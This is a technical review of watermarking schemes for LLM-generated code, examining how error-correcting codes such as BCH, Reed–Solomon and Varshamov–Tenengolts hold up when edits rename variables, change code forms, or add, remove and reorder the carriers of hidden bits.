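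Of the 44 possible single flips, only 12 return the right payload. Sixteen return the wrong one, and the other 16 produce a word such as 0011, which is two flips away from every codeword. With payload 11, every flip gives a wrong answer. These flips are in the codeword, so they do harm only when the damaged channel also passes the parity check. Otherwise, the decoder reads nothing from that channel.

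### Why the short code worked in ACW

The BCH code comes from an earlier scheme, *ACW* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which used it for a narrower purpose. *ACW* builds a watermark from 46 transformations, such as removing an unnecessary `else` or ordering the two sides of an addition according to a secret hash function. Every transformation is *idempotent*, which means that applying it a second time changes nothing. To read a bit, the decoder applies the transformation to the program. If the program stays the same, the transformation was already there and the bit is 1; otherwise, the bit is 0.

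ACW embeds a 0 by leaving the code as the model wrote it. Sometimes the model has already written the transformed form, so the decoder mistakenly reads a 1. The opposite error should not occur in unedited code, because any transformation ACW applied to embed a 1 is still in place. If errors only ever turn 0 into 1, the short code can correct one of them. For example, a reading of 0001 must then have come from 0000, because 0101 could produce it only if a 1 became a 0.

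The test results fit this account. In StarCoder's answers to MBPP, correction raised exact recovery of the payload 00 from 73.64% to 99.22%. For the payload 11, which is encoded as 1111, correction made no difference in any of the five sets of programs, because the encoded payload has no 0 that could turn into a 1.

Li and colleagues chose the short code because their programs had so few applicable transformations to carry bits. They give the (7,4) code as the usual minimum for BCH, but it needs seven applicable transformations, and fewer than ten programs in each of their sets had that many.

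An editor can turn a 1 into a 0 by undoing a transformation, and the error-correcting code is not designed to correct that change. MATRIX also removes the reason for using this code. It reverses a transformation wherever it needs a 0, so the natural errors seen in ACW no longer arise. By design, MATRIX embeds the same words that Li and colleagues list as damaged versions of each codeword.

### Does ACW carry a payload?

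ACW can carry a two-bit payload, enough to tell four models apart, although Choi and colleagues put its payload at zero bits. The 2024 design applies a first batch of transformations to show that the code is marked, then uses the next four transformations for a codeword. Nie and colleagues test ACW's recovery of the same four codewords that they use for MATRIX.

The confusion is understandable, because ACW also works without a payload. When Li and colleagues tested detection and editing, they used every applicable transformation as part of the sign and left none for a codeword. *Efficient and universal watermarking for LLM-generated code detection* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) later presented ACW as a detector, and Choi and colleagues cite ACW under that title. ACW's published results therefore do not show whether its payload survives editing.

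The sign has no error correction. If an edit undoes even one of its transformations, the decoder reports that the program is unmarked and doesn't decode the codeword. Li and colleagues still detected 86% to 94% of marked programs after running Pyupgrade, a tool that modernises Python code. Choi and colleagues detected none after any of their edits, each of which either renamed variables or changed one kind of code form. A tool not designed to remove the mark may leave all of the sign's transformations intact, but a small edit that undoes one of them is enough to defeat the detector.

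### Hiding the codeword uses up the correction

ACW gives each bit its own transformation, so programs with the same payload share a visible pattern. Someone who collects enough of them could work out which transformation holds which bit. To prevent this, Nie and colleagues' MATRIX embeds a random word within the correction radius of the codeword. The decoder corrects the difference as an error, but any bits the embedder flips use up correction capacity that would otherwise protect against edits to the program.

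The (7,4) code, which corrects one flip, shows the drawback most clearly. It encodes the payload 0110 as 0110001. Suppose MATRIX flips the last bit for concealment and embeds 0110000. If nobody edits the program, the decoder restores the last bit and returns 0110.

Now suppose an edit flips the first bit, so that the decoder receives 1110000. The true codeword is two flips away, but another codeword, 1110100, is only one flip away, so the decoder returns 1110. Flipping any other bit that MATRIX did not change also leads to a wrong payload. Flipping the last bit is harmless because it restores the codeword. Six of the seven possible flips therefore produce a miscorrection, whereas the decoder would correct any one of the seven if the program carried the plain codeword.

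If MATRIX is equally likely to choose the codeword or any of its seven neighbours, one random bit flip causes it to return the wrong payload three times in four, with no sign of an error.

The longer (63,24) code corrects seven flips, so an embedder that used two of them for concealment would leave five for edits. But if the embedder were equally likely to choose any word within that seven-flip radius, as MATRIX's description suggests, it would leave almost no correction for edits. Of the words within the radius, 88% are exactly seven flips from the codeword, because far more words lie at the edge than near the centre. In those cases, one more flip in a position the embedder left unchanged exceeds the guarantee.

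MATRIX can also vary its output without using up any correction, because many settings of the carriers can represent the same codeword and MATRIX already picks one at random. With 12 carriers, groups of three, a threshold of two and four equations, each codeword has about 16 settings on average, though the number depends on the matrix.

In concealment tests across four payloads, Nie and colleagues found that individual carriers held a 1 in roughly 30% to 90% of programs, and that no carrier consistently followed a particular payload bit. They credit both the random choice of word and the many solutions to the equations, but the tests do not separate the two effects. For the payload 11, MATRIX has only one word to embed, so all the variety must come from the equations. An embedder could rely on the equations alone and keep the whole correction radius for edits, but it would lose some variety.

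### Short programs get no code at all

MATRIX uses the BCH code only in a channel with enough carriers for the whole codeword. If there are too few, it embeds the payload without check bits. If there are only one or two carriers, it embeds the organisation's fixed pattern and leaves out the personal payload. When each bit uses a group of three carriers, a four-bit codeword needs 12 carriers and a two-bit payload without check bits needs six. The shortest programs therefore get no error correction, whichever BCH code the provider chose.

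The fallback also weakens the parity check because a bare two-bit payload has only two equations. A channel with random carriers satisfies both about one time in four.

Programs this short are common in the tests. Only 70 of GPT-4's answers to HumanEval's 164 tasks had room for the four-bit codeword. Nie and colleagues also tested the (7,4) code on 760 programs from APPS. MATRIX could mark 361 of them, or 47.5%. It detected the mark in all 361, recovered every payload, and falsely detected a mark in 0.3% of unmarked programs. ACW could mark only three. This shows that MATRIX makes much better use of a program's limited room, but the test included no edits, so it did not measure how well the seven-bit code corrects the errors they cause.

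Stronger codes would exclude many more programs because they need more carriers. The (15,7) code corrects two flips and would need 45 carriers in a channel, or 15 variables in the name channel. The (63,24) code would need 63 variables. The GPT-3.5 programs that Li and colleagues took from APPS average about 13 lines.

Text has more room for a watermark than code does. Janas and colleagues encode payloads of 16 to 24 bits in 127-bit BCH codewords, with one token per bit. At that length, a BCH code that can hold a 24-bit payload corrects up to 21 flipped bits.

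### Correction bits that do not correct edits

Some watermarks have "error correction bits" that serve a different purpose. *MCGMark* (2024) presents a watermark, added as the code is generated, for tracing malicious code to the user who requested it. Of the watermark's 24 bits, 12 hold the payload and 12 are for correction.

At each marked position, MCGMark splits the model's vocabulary into two halves, one standing for 1 and the other for 0. Sometimes the model gives a much higher probability to a token from the wrong half, and forcing a different choice could spoil the program. MCGMark then allows that token and sets a correction bit to 1 to record the error. After writing the payload bits, it writes the correction bits into later tokens, allowing no exceptions. The decoder flips every payload bit whose correction bit is 1.

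Error correction works well for errors that the embedder detects. MCGMark recovered 353 of the 361 marks it successfully embedded with DeepSeek-Coder, but almost none when decoding without the correction bits.

*MCGMark*'s correction bits cannot repair later edits. If an edit flips a payload bit, that bit comes out wrong. If an edit flips a correction bit, the decoder reverses a correct payload bit or fails to reverse a wrong one. Every possible 24-bit word therefore decodes to some payload, and changing any single bit changes the result, so the minimum distance is 1. The 12 payload bits now depend on 24 bits surviving. *MCGMark* notes that these correction bits differ from error-correcting codes in the usual sense.

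MCGMark resists editing mainly because of where it places the bits. It avoids identifiers, comments, assignments and comparisons, which people can easily change without breaking a program. In a test with 1,200 edits to 50 marked programs, about 95% of the edits left the mark intact. MCGMark also repeats the mark if the program is long enough, but its decoder reports a failure when the copies conflict instead of taking a vote.

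### What the second channel adds

MATRIX's two channels protect the payload against renaming better than its BCH code does. Nie and colleagues argue that when an edit damages the payload in one channel, it survives in the other. In one of their examples, an editor replaces a meaningful variable name with a random string of letters. The form channel still passes its check because the code forms stay the same.

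A short BCH code could not provide this advantage. Renaming every variable in a program may damage every group in the name channel, which is far more than any code of this size could correct. Renaming leaves the form channel untouched, so that channel has nothing to correct and still returns the right payload. The detection rate of 96% to 98.67% after renaming is therefore probably close to the rate at which MATRIX could have recovered the payload, though Nie and colleagues did not measure recovery.

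The two channels also suit the way people edit code. A programmer who dislikes the variable names will often change many of them at once, and an automatic refactoring tool may change every loop of a certain kind. Either edit damages mostly one channel.

The guarantee holds only if at least one channel remains intact. Under the matrix condition described earlier, changing one carrier in each channel is enough to break it, because each channel then either fails its check or passes a wrong bit to an error-correcting code that may not correct it. This is true however many variables and code forms the rest of the program contains.

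A damaged channel can also pass its check by chance and return a payload that differs from the intact channel's. Two differing copies provide no majority, and Nie and colleagues give no rule for choosing between them. A conservative decoder would report the conflict. Requiring both channels to pass and agree would reduce false accusations further, but then an edit to either channel could remove the mark.

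Nie and colleagues show one program that still passes after changes to both its names and its code forms, so damage to both channels does not always defeat the watermark. It is still much more serious than damage to one, since detection fell to about half when GPT-4o rewrote whole programs.

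## How many hidden bits does one edit to the code change?

One edit to a program can change no hidden bits, one or two, or more than 20. A BCH code that corrects seven flipped bits is therefore not guaranteed to protect a payload against seven edits. Reformatting a whole file can leave every hidden bit unchanged, but applying one variable-naming rule throughout it can flip more bits than any error-correcting code of that length is guaranteed to correct.

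Edits and errors are easier to equate in ordinary prose than in code. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (2023) explicitly assumes that if the error-correcting code tolerates 10% of errors, the watermark will survive the replacement of 10% of the words. An editor can replace words in prose one at a time, but someone who renames a variable in a program has to change it everywhere it appears, or the program stops working. Zhang and colleagues make a similar point about MATRIX, whose BCH code helps with wrong bits but does not address an edit that restructures the whole program.

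### Five edits to one file

Choi and colleagues describe a typical file from the middle of their collection, where files average 94 lines. It has 21 variable names that can hold two bits each: snake_case means 00, camelCase 01, PascalCase 10 and ALL_CAPS 11. It also has 22 places where the code can take either of two equivalent forms, and each place holds one bit. Together, the names and places hold 21 × 2 + 22 = 64 bits.

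| Edit | Hidden bits that change, out of 64 |
|---|---|
| Change the spacing, line breaks or comments | 0 |
| Turn one comparison round | 1 |
| Change one variable's naming style | 1 or 2 |
| Put the two sides of every addition in a fixed order | about 4 |
| Put every variable name in snake_case | about 21 |

The last two figures are estimates. Files of this size average eight carriers that depend on the order of two operands, as in `a + b` and `b + a`. About half of the embedded bits are 0s and half are 1s, so a rule that imposes one order leaves about half of these carriers unchanged. The same goes for the 42 bits in the names.

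This file has just enough room for the 63-bit codeword of the (63,24) BCH code, which corrects up to seven flipped bits. The code would withstand any seven edits that flip one bit each. It would withstand only three changes of naming style that flip both of a name's bits, such as PascalCase to camelCase (10 to 01), because a fourth would bring the total to eight. It would probably withstand an edit that put the operands of every addition in a fixed order, but not one that swapped the operands in all eight additions. Putting every name in snake_case flips about a third of the codeword, and no binary code with this many possible payloads can guarantee recovery when more than a quarter of its bits are flipped.

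### Names are the likeliest thing to change

Python programmers have a good reason to make the most damaging edit in the table. PEP 8, the language's official style guide, sets snake_case for variable names, according to Finer's *How to Write Beautiful Python Code With PEP 8*. The University of Vermont's *Importance of style* tells students never to use camelCase, and to use capitalised words only for classes and ALL_CAPS only for constants. Choi and colleagues' embedder puts about three-quarters of the names into one of those other three styles, so some 16 of the 21 names in the typical file would break the convention.

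AI coding tools also rename things often. *Agentic Refactoring* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 32,611 changes that such tools made to open-source Java projects to improve the code without altering its behaviour. Renaming a variable was the most frequent kind, at 7.6%. In one example, a tool standardised method names across several files. The percentage counts individual changes, so it does not measure how often a tool restyled every name in a file.

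Renamings do the most harm when they all fall in one file. Figures for SrcMarker, the earlier scheme that marks both names and code forms, give an idea of the damage. Mohamed, Fathy and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Watermarking of Software Repositories via Module Placement*, cite a fall in its bit accuracy from 97.26% to 62.68% when all variables are replaced, which leaves more than a third of the bits wrong.

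### Carriers that lose fewer bits to a renaming

The damage from renaming an identifier depends on how a scheme uses the name. In MATRIX, all the carriers in one name count towards a single codeword bit, so renaming it flips at most that bit, although the channel may still fail the parity equations and be rejected.

Mohamed and colleagues built PlaceMark, which hides the payload in the choice of folders for a project's files instead of in local variable names. A file that could sit in any of eight folders holds three bits. In 216 trials, they renamed up to 100% of local variables, inserted unused code and print statements, and wrapped statements in error handling, and the payload survived intact every time.

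In PlaceMark, moving a file is especially damaging because it can change all three of the file's bits at once. Renaming a file, or a function or class defined at its top level, also does damage, because the decoder uses those names to work out which bits the file holds and when to read them. The scheme also needs a whole project. Nine of the ten projects tested had room for 249 to 2,166 bits, but a single function copied elsewhere keeps none of the arrangement that carries the bits.

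### When a renaming damages the words around it

Generation-time watermarks are encoded in the choice of tokens, so the damage from an edit depends on how many tokens it changes. *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* (2023) proves a limit on this damage for Unigram, a watermark that favours one fixed set of tokens and carries no payload. The detector's score measures how far the number of favoured tokens exceeds what chance would give, and the theorem limits how much a given number of token insertions, deletions and replacements can lower it. For a 300-token program with a quarter of the vocabulary favoured, each edited token can lower the score by at most 0.065, so 36 edited tokens can lower it by at most 2.3.

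The theorem counts token edits, though, so renaming a variable that appears 12 times counts as at least 12 edits. *Is the Watermarking of LLM-Generated Code Robust?* (Suresh, Ugare and colleagues, 2024) tested Unigram on Python programs written by Llama-7B. It ran the detector on three functions at a time, about 300 tokens, and required a score above 3 to count a sample as watermarked. The detector found 76% of the watermarked samples before editing and 20% after five random renamings.

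A second watermark, UMD, fell only from 79% to 57% under the same edits, although Unigram has the stronger guarantee per token. UMD picks a new set of favoured tokens at each step. Unigram probably fell further because it counts a favoured name every time it appears, so one renaming removes all those points at once.

With a multi-bit payload, a renaming can also damage tokens that nobody changed. Xu and colleagues explain that earlier schemes use the preceding tokens to decide which part of the payload each token counts towards. If one of those preceding tokens is a renamed variable, the decoder may assign the next token's vote to the wrong part. SynMark instead uses a neural network trained to give equivalent versions of a program the same assignment. Their results for an 8-bit payload in programs by the model OpenCoder include two of the earlier schemes, MPAC and XMark:

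| Scheme | Bit accuracy, unedited | After renaming | After changes to code forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPAC | 77.74% | 71.45% | 60.66% |
| XMark | 75.00% | 67.51% | 55.09% |
| SynMark | 80.26% | 77.61% | 64.21% |

The changes in the last column were only one to three rewrites of loops, conditions, declarations and similar code. They raised XMark's bit error rate close to the 50% expected from guessing. SynMark did better, helped by a decoder trained on the same kinds of edit, but 36% of its bits were still wrong. All three schemes also got about 20% to 25% of the bits wrong before any edits, which would leave a BCH code little room to correct further damage.

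### Spreading the damage over 32 bits

Choi and colleagues try to stop an edit from concentrating its damage on a few bits. They add check bits to the 24-bit payload and use a secret key to spread the codeword over the whole file, so that each bit gets votes from several carriers. Their main scheme adds 4t check bits (eight at t = 2 and 32 at t = 8), where t is a setting and not the correction radius.

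At t = 2 the codeword has 32 bits, and a typical file has 64 votes, two for each bit. If an edit reverses three of the code forms, the three wrong votes will almost certainly fall on different bits. Each of those bits is then tied, and the check bits can usually fill in the ties as erasures.

Suppose someone converts all the names to snake_case. About 21 votes are wrong, and since no bit has more than two votes, at least 11 bits are damaged. Eight check bits can fill in at most eight erasures, so the payload is lost. The key does not help here, because an editor who changes every name does not need to know which bit each one counts towards.

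### Larger files do much better

The number of votes per bit depends on file size. Choi and colleagues sorted human-written Python programming-contest solutions into five groups and tested 250 from each. The last two columns show how often they recovered the payload at t = 2 after renaming eight variables and after editing every carrier that uses operand order.

| Room in bits | Files in collection | Average lines | Names per file | Code forms per file | Eight renamings | Operand order |
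|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32–39 | 15,201 | 42 | 11.9 | 10.9 | 1.6% | 41.6% |
| 40–55 | 12,308 | 60 | 15.6 | 14.4 | 5.2% | 63.2% |
| 56–87 | 5,787 | 94 | 21.9 | 22.1 | 59.6% | 70.4% |
| 88–151 | 1,419 | 153 | 33.8 | 34.2 | 100% | 80.0% |
| 152 or more | 300 | 463 | 70.6 | 74.6 | 99.6% | 81.6% |

Eight renamings change two-thirds of the names in the smallest files and about a ninth in the largest, so part of the improvement in larger files is due to a milder edit. Large files are also rare, with 5% of the collection in the last two rows and 79% in the first two. Weighting the five rows by the number of files gives a recovery rate of about 17% after eight renamings and 56% after the edit to operand order. The table excludes files with room for fewer than 32 bits because they cannot hold the shortest codeword.

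Programs written by models follow the same pattern. GPT-4.1's solutions averaged 32 names and 27 code forms, and 58.8% of them kept the payload after eight renamings. Llama 4's programs were shorter, averaging 18 names and 15 code forms, and 24.4% of them kept the payload. GPT-4.1's rate was slightly higher after 16 renamings, at 61.0%, probably because only the longer programs have 16 variables to rename.

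### More check bits can make recovery worse

Choi and colleagues' main comparison changes two things at once. It pairs t = 2 with the smallest files and t = 8 with the 56–87-bit group. Recovery after eight renamings rises from 1.6% to 97.6%, while recovery after the edit to operand order falls from 41.6% to 29.9%. Their appendix also gives results for t = 2 on the 56–87-bit group, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the check bits from that of file size:

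| Edit to files with room for 56–87 bits | Recovered, t = 2 | Recovered, t = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Rename eight variables | 59.6% | 97.6% |
| Rename sixteen variables | 29.0% | 16.2% |
| Change operand order, `a + b` | 70.4% | 29.9% |
| Change the order of `x == y` | 86.8% | 49.8% |
| Turn comparisons round | 95.2% | 59.8% |
| Change loops and comprehensions | 99.2% | 76.5% |

Against renaming, larger files account for 58 percentage points of the improvement and the extra check bits for 38. For operand order, the gain from larger files offsets most of the harm from the extra check bits in the original comparison. Larger files raise recovery from 41.6% to 70.4%, and the extra check bits then lower it to 29.9%.

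This happens because more check bits leave fewer votes for each bit. At t = 8 the codeword has 56 bits, so with the typical file's 64 votes, eight bits get two votes each and the other 48 get only one. An edit that reverses one code form ties the vote if its bit has two votes, and makes the decoder read the wrong value if it has one.

Renaming to a random name seems to cause erasures instead of wrong votes. If the new name has no recognisable style, its votes disappear, leaving missing bits at positions the decoder can identify. The 32 check bits are good at filling in these gaps. They help little against wrong votes, because the decoder that Choi and colleagues describe solves only for the erased bits and treats all the others as correct. One undetected flip usually makes the equations unsolvable. If the erasures have already used up most of the check bits, the equations may still have a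 solution, in which case the decoder returns the wrong payload.

Their tests with random flips support this reading. At a flip rate of one in ten, they recovered 9.8% of the payloads in the smallest files. Those files average about 23 carriers, and if each flips independently, the chance that none flips is 9%. So in small files the scheme recovered the payload about as often as random flips would miss every carrier.

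### Do the theorems cover these edits?

Choi and colleagues prove several limits on how an edit can affect the hidden bits. The limit for formatting edits holds exactly. Changing spacing, comments, blank lines or the order of imports changes no hidden bits, because no carrier depends on them.

The firm guarantee for renaming applies to a second version of the scheme that uses a Reed–Solomon code with four-bit symbols and 2t check symbols. In this version, t is the correction radius, counted in symbols. The theorem guarantees recovery after any t renamings. Each renaming damages at most two bits, and therefore at most two symbols, so t renamings damage at most 2t symbols. The proof treats these as erasures, and the code can fill in 2t of them.

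Renaming a variable from one valid style to another produces an erasure only if a second vote conflicts with it. Otherwise the decoder reads a wrong bit, and a wrong symbol uses two units of the code's correction capacity, while an erased one uses one. A change from camelCase to snake_case flips only one bit, so it stays within the proof's bound. A change from PascalCase to camelCase flips both bits and can use four units, twice what the proof allows. At t = 2, two such renamings can defeat a code that should survive them. Putting both bits of a name in the same symbol would restore the guarantee, because each renaming would then damage one symbol instead of two.

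The theorem on code forms shows that if fewer than half of all the votes are wrong, each bit keeps a correct majority on average over all possible keys, but any one file may do worse. With two votes per bit, a single wrong vote removes the majority. In practice the scheme fails well before half the votes are wrong. When Choi and colleagues flipped 30% of the carriers at random, they recovered 13.0% of payloads in the largest files, 0.4% in the next group and none in the other three.

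They also calculate that an editor without the key must change (2t + 1) × v/2 votes, where v is the number of votes per bit and v/2 is rounded up. At t = 2 with two votes per bit, that is five votes. Reversing every addition in the typical file would change eight votes.

With three votes per bit, the formula gives ten, which is too high. Two wrong votes out of three produce a wrong bit, not a tie, and the Reed–Solomon code is guaranteed to correct only up to two wrong symbols. Six wrong votes can therefore exceed that limit by flipping one bit in each of three symbols. An editor with the key could target those six votes, but an editor without it who changes carriers one at a time would usually need more.

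### A Reed–Solomon code that is too long

At t = 8 the Reed–Solomon guarantee fails altogether. The codeword has 22 symbols, made up of six payload symbols and 16 check symbols. The decoder tests it with a matrix that has one column for each symbol, built from powers of α, the element that generates the field. A field with 16 elements has only 15 that are not zero, so the powers repeat after 15 steps (α¹⁵ = α⁰ = 1). Columns 15 to 21 are therefore the same as columns 0 to 6.

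A word with the same non-zero symbol in positions 0 and 15, and zeros everywhere else, passes every test, because any element added to itself gives zero and so the two identical columns cancel. This word is a codeword that differs from the all-zero codeword in two symbols. The minimum distance is therefore 2, not the 17 stated in the theorem, and the code cannot guarantee to correct even one wrong symbol. The construction is sound at t = 2 and t = 4, which need 10 and 14 symbols. For t = 8 it would need a larger field, such as one with 32 elements and five-bit symbols.

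This mistake does not affect the test results, because Choi and colleagues ran their tests with the other version, which uses randomly chosen binary checks. The Reed–Solomon codeword would have needed 88 bits at t = 8, one more than the largest file in the 56–87-bit group could hold. The 97.6% recovery after eight renamings, which they cite alongside the renaming theorem, is therefore not evidence for the Reed–Solomon guarantee.

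The version they tested has only a probabilistic guarantee, and their formula for it is also wrong. They put the chance of filling in four erasures with eight check bits at about 30%. The standard formula for a random binary matrix with m rows gives the chance of filling in e erasures as

(1 − 2⁻ᵐ) × (1 − 2⁻⁽ᵐ⁻¹⁾) × … × (1 − 2⁻⁽ᵐ⁻ᵉ⁺¹⁾)

With m = 8 this is 94% for four erasures and 29% for eight. Their figure of more than 99% for up to three erasures is close to the standard formula's result, so only the figure for four is much too low. In tests, they recovered 98.4% of payloads in the smallest files after four renamings. The rate should have been far lower if every renaming had erased two bits, which suggests the random names often did less damage than that.

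### What the 17 tests cover

Choi and colleagues count 17 types of edit. Five rename 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 variables at random. Eight change all the carriers of one code form, and four flip 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of carriers at random. None converts every name to snake_case, although that is the convention in the language's style guide, and none combines two kinds of edit, such as renaming some variables and reordering the additions.

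Some recovery rates are also high because the edit had almost nothing to change. Files in the 56–87-bit group average 0.2 carriers that use Python's one-line conditional and 0.3 that use a check for `None`. At t = 8, recovery after the edits that target these carriers was 95.6% and 97.2%, respectively, but most of the files had no such carrier.

All 17 edits change the values of existing carriers or make them unreadable. None adds a carrier or changes the order in which the decoder reads them, so every surviving vote still counts towards the right bit.

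## What happens when edits add, remove or reorder carriers?

A BCH decoder needs each bit's position in the codeword. If an edit removes one carrier, the decoder reads every later bit in the wrong position, so a code that corrects any seven flipped bits may fail to correct a single missing one. Engineers call this *loss of synchronisation*.

If the (63,24) code stores one bit in each carrier and someone deletes the statement that holds the tenth bit, the decoder still reads the first nine bits correctly. It then reads the 11th bit as the tenth, the 12th as the 11th, and so on, and fills the last position from whatever carrier comes next. All 54 positions from the tenth onward take their bits from the wrong carriers. Two bits match about half the time, so about 27 of these positions are wrong, which is more than the correction radius of seven. The payload is certain to survive only if the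 missing carrier is one of the last seven, because then at most seven positions can be wrong.

### The decoder may return someone else's payload

The (63,24) decoder reports a failure for 99.9% of random words, but a shifted codeword is not random. BCH codes are *cyclic*, meaning that moving the first bit of a codeword to the end and every other bit one place to the left gives another codeword. In the (15,7) code, this rotation multiplies the label of every 1 by α and the cube of that label by α³. The sum of the labels and the sum of their cubes were both zero, so they stay zero.

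The (15,7) codeword for the payload 0000110 is 0000110 10010101. If an edit removes the first carrier, the other 14 bits move left and the decoder reads 0001101 0010101, followed by one bit from elsewhere in the file. If that bit is 0, the result is a valid codeword for the payload 0001101. If it is 1, the decoder changes it to 0 and returns the same wrong payload.

The same thing usually happens in the 63-bit example. The damaged word is about 27 bit flips from the true codeword, but it can differ from the rotated codeword only in the first nine positions and the last one. If the bits behave like coin tosses, about five of those ten differ on average. About 95% of the time, no more than seven differ, and the decoder returns the rotated codeword's payload. If the missing carrier is near the middle, the word is about 16 flips from both codewords, and the decoder nearly always reports a failure.

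A designer can avoid these miscorrections by storing the codeword's bits in a scrambled order. If a carrier is missing, the decoder then usually reports a failure, but the payload is still lost.

### Inserted statements, moved functions and copied fragments

Any new statement that contains a carrier, such as a check with a comparison, shifts all later bits one place to the right. If the same edit removes a carrier further down, only the bits between the two carriers shift. Replacing one statement with another nearby may therefore do little damage, but adding such a statement at the top of the file may destroy the payload.

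The damage from reordering depends on which functions move and where they go. Suppose a file has 21 functions with three carriers each. Swapping two functions changes at most six positions, which the (63,24) code corrects. Moving the first function to the end of the file rotates the codeword by three places. The decoder then finds nothing to correct and almost always returns the wrong payload, although the program usually behaves as before. Swapping two functions that have different numbers of carriers also shifts every carrier between them.

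Copying a fragment also loses its position in the original sequence of carriers. If that position were known, the decoder could treat the missing carriers as erasures. The (63,24) code can fill in 14 erasures, so 49 consecutive carriers would be enough. Without the position, the decoder has to try all 15 possible starting points for a 49-carrier fragment. Because the code is cyclic, each one gives a valid codeword, leaving up to 15 candidate payloads and no way to choose between them. If the bits were placed in a scrambled order, normally only the right starting point would give a valid codeword.

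Marking each function separately would help with reordering and copying. Nie and colleagues argue that this is enough for most purposes because people tend to reuse complete units of code, though they accept that MATRIX cannot read fragments that do not parse. But each function then needs room for a whole codeword, which takes 12 carriers in MATRIX even for the four-bit code.

### Decoders that count the carriers first

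MATRIX is also vulnerable because the way its decoder reads the carriers depends on how many there are. A program with exactly 12 carriers in its form channel has just enough for the four-bit codeword. If an edit removes one, the decoder counts 11 and treats the channel as holding a bare two-bit payload. It then uses a different parity-check matrix and reads only the first six carriers.

Adding or removing carriers can also cause errors when the count stays above the threshold. MATRIX sorts the form carriers by type of transformation and divides them into consecutive groups of three. A new carrier of an early type therefore pushes one carrier across every later group boundary, while a new carrier of the last type may fall outside the groups that MATRIX uses and have no effect. The name channel can still supply the payload, unless the same edit also adds or removes a variable. Inserting a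 loop with its own variable could disturb both channels. Detection stayed at 92–98% in Nie and colleagues' refactoring test, but the test does not separate the effect of added or lost carriers from that of changed ones.

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that inserting unused code may shift the numbering of their carriers, though none of their 17 tests does this. Their decoder lists all the variable names before all the code forms, so even a new variable in the last line of their typical file would shift the 22 votes from code forms. About 11 of those votes would then be wrong, mostly on different bits, leaving too many errors for the eight check bits to repair. The damage could be greater because the decoder also rebuilds its secret mapping from the number of carriers it finds.

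Mohamed and colleagues measured this kind of damage in PlaceMark, which stores bits in the choice of folder for each file. PlaceMark normally selects carrier files by their contents, so moving a file can change the bits it carries but not the list of carriers. For comparison, they tested a rule that excluded files according to their current folder. Under that rule, moving half the files in the web framework Django added 31 carriers to the original 160 and removed 17.

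| Files moved in Django | Wrong bits out of 64, carrier list unchanged | Wrong bits out of 64, carrier list changed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.1 | 12.6 |
| 50% | 15.9 | 34.3 |

Guessing would get 32 bits wrong. The edits were the same in both columns, so the difference comes from the decoder's choice of carriers.

The result was similar in another project, Pylint, because PlaceMark still used one folder-based rule there. Moving 5% of the files at random changed the list of carriers and made about 18 of 64 bits wrong. An attack aimed at the carriers left the list intact and made only about three bits wrong, although it moved twice as many of the files that held the payload.

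### Codes that can correct a deletion

The usual measure for this kind of error is *Levenshtein distance*, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one string into another. The strings 010101 and 101010 differ in all six positions, but their Levenshtein distance is two, because deleting the first 0 and adding a 0 at the end turns the first string into the second.

In BCH codes like those above, turning one codeword into another takes many bit flips, but a single deletion and a single insertion can turn a codeword into its rotation by one bit, which is also a codeword. Removing the first bit of the original codeword and the last bit of the rotated one leaves identical strings, so no decoder can determine which codeword was sent. Such a code therefore cannot guarantee to correct even one deletion, however many flips it corrects. Comparing the damaged string with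 every codeword by Levenshtein distance would not help here, because the two codewords would tie.

Varshamov–Tenengolts codes correct any single deletion. Rom Varshamov and Grigory Tenengolts introduced them in 1965 for a different kind of error, and Vladimir Levenshtein then showed that they work for deletions. A string of n bits belongs to the code if the positions of its 1s, counted from the left, add up to a multiple of n + 1. For example, with n = 6, the string 110100 belongs to the code because its 1s are in positions 1, 2 and 4, which add up to 7.

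The decoder counts the 1s in the shortened string, w, and works out the smallest number D that would bring the total back to a multiple of n + 1. There are two cases:

- If D is at most w, the missing bit is a 0, and it belongs where it has exactly D 1s to its right.
- If D is greater than w, the missing bit is a 1, and it belongs where it has exactly D − w − 1 zeros to its left.

Suppose 110100 loses its third bit and becomes 11100. The 1s are now in positions 1, 2 and 3, which add up to 6, so D = 1 and w = 3. The missing bit is therefore a 0 with one 1 to its right, and reinserting it restores 110100. Removing a 0 lowers the total by the number of 1s to its right, because each of them moves down one position. Removing a 1 lowers the total by more than w, so the decoder can distinguish the two cases.

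With 63 bits, the code has at least 2⁵⁷ codewords, so this protection needs only about six check bits, the same as a BCH code that corrects one flip. The code can correct one deletion or one insertion, but not two deletions. A slightly larger version can correct one deletion, one insertion or one flip.

Several deletions are much harder to correct because the positions of the missing bits are unknown. If a 63-bit word loses seven bits, there are 2⁷ = 128 possible originals when the positions are known and about 629 million when they are not. The BCH method of adding more sums does not carry over easily to deletions. Each missing bit also moves the bits after it, so its effect on the sums depends on the rest of the string and on the other deletions. Published codes for several deletions generally need more check bits than a BCH code needs for the same number of flips, and short programs have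 little room for extra bits.

### Fixed markers in the text

Another remedy is to insert a known pattern at regular intervals so the decoder can find its place again after a gap. *ARGH-Mark* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this in a generation-time watermark for prose. Each token holds one bit. The scheme encodes every four payload bits as eight with an extended Hamming code, which corrects one flipped bit, and repeats the codeword throughout the text with a marker such as 101 before every few copies.

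The decoder looks for places where at least two of the marker's three bits match and keeps a pair of markers only if the distance between them is about right. It discards the text between mismatched pairs, takes a majority vote over the remaining copies, and then applies the Hamming code. A deleted word therefore spoils only one stretch of text, not everything after it.

Li and colleagues measured how often they recovered an entire 16-bit payload from 384-token texts. The comparison scheme, ECC, uses a Reed–Solomon code.

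| Edit | ARGH-Mark | ECC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| Tokens deleted | 95.0% | 73.0% |
| Tokens added | 99.9% | 74.0% |
| Tokens replaced | 91.0% | 72.0% |

The paper does not report the share of tokens that each attack changed, so it is hard to tell how severe the edits were. The markers may also account for only part of the robustness. In a separate test on 200-token texts, removing the markers lowered robustness by 1.5 percentage points, while removing the Hamming code lowered it by 3.5.

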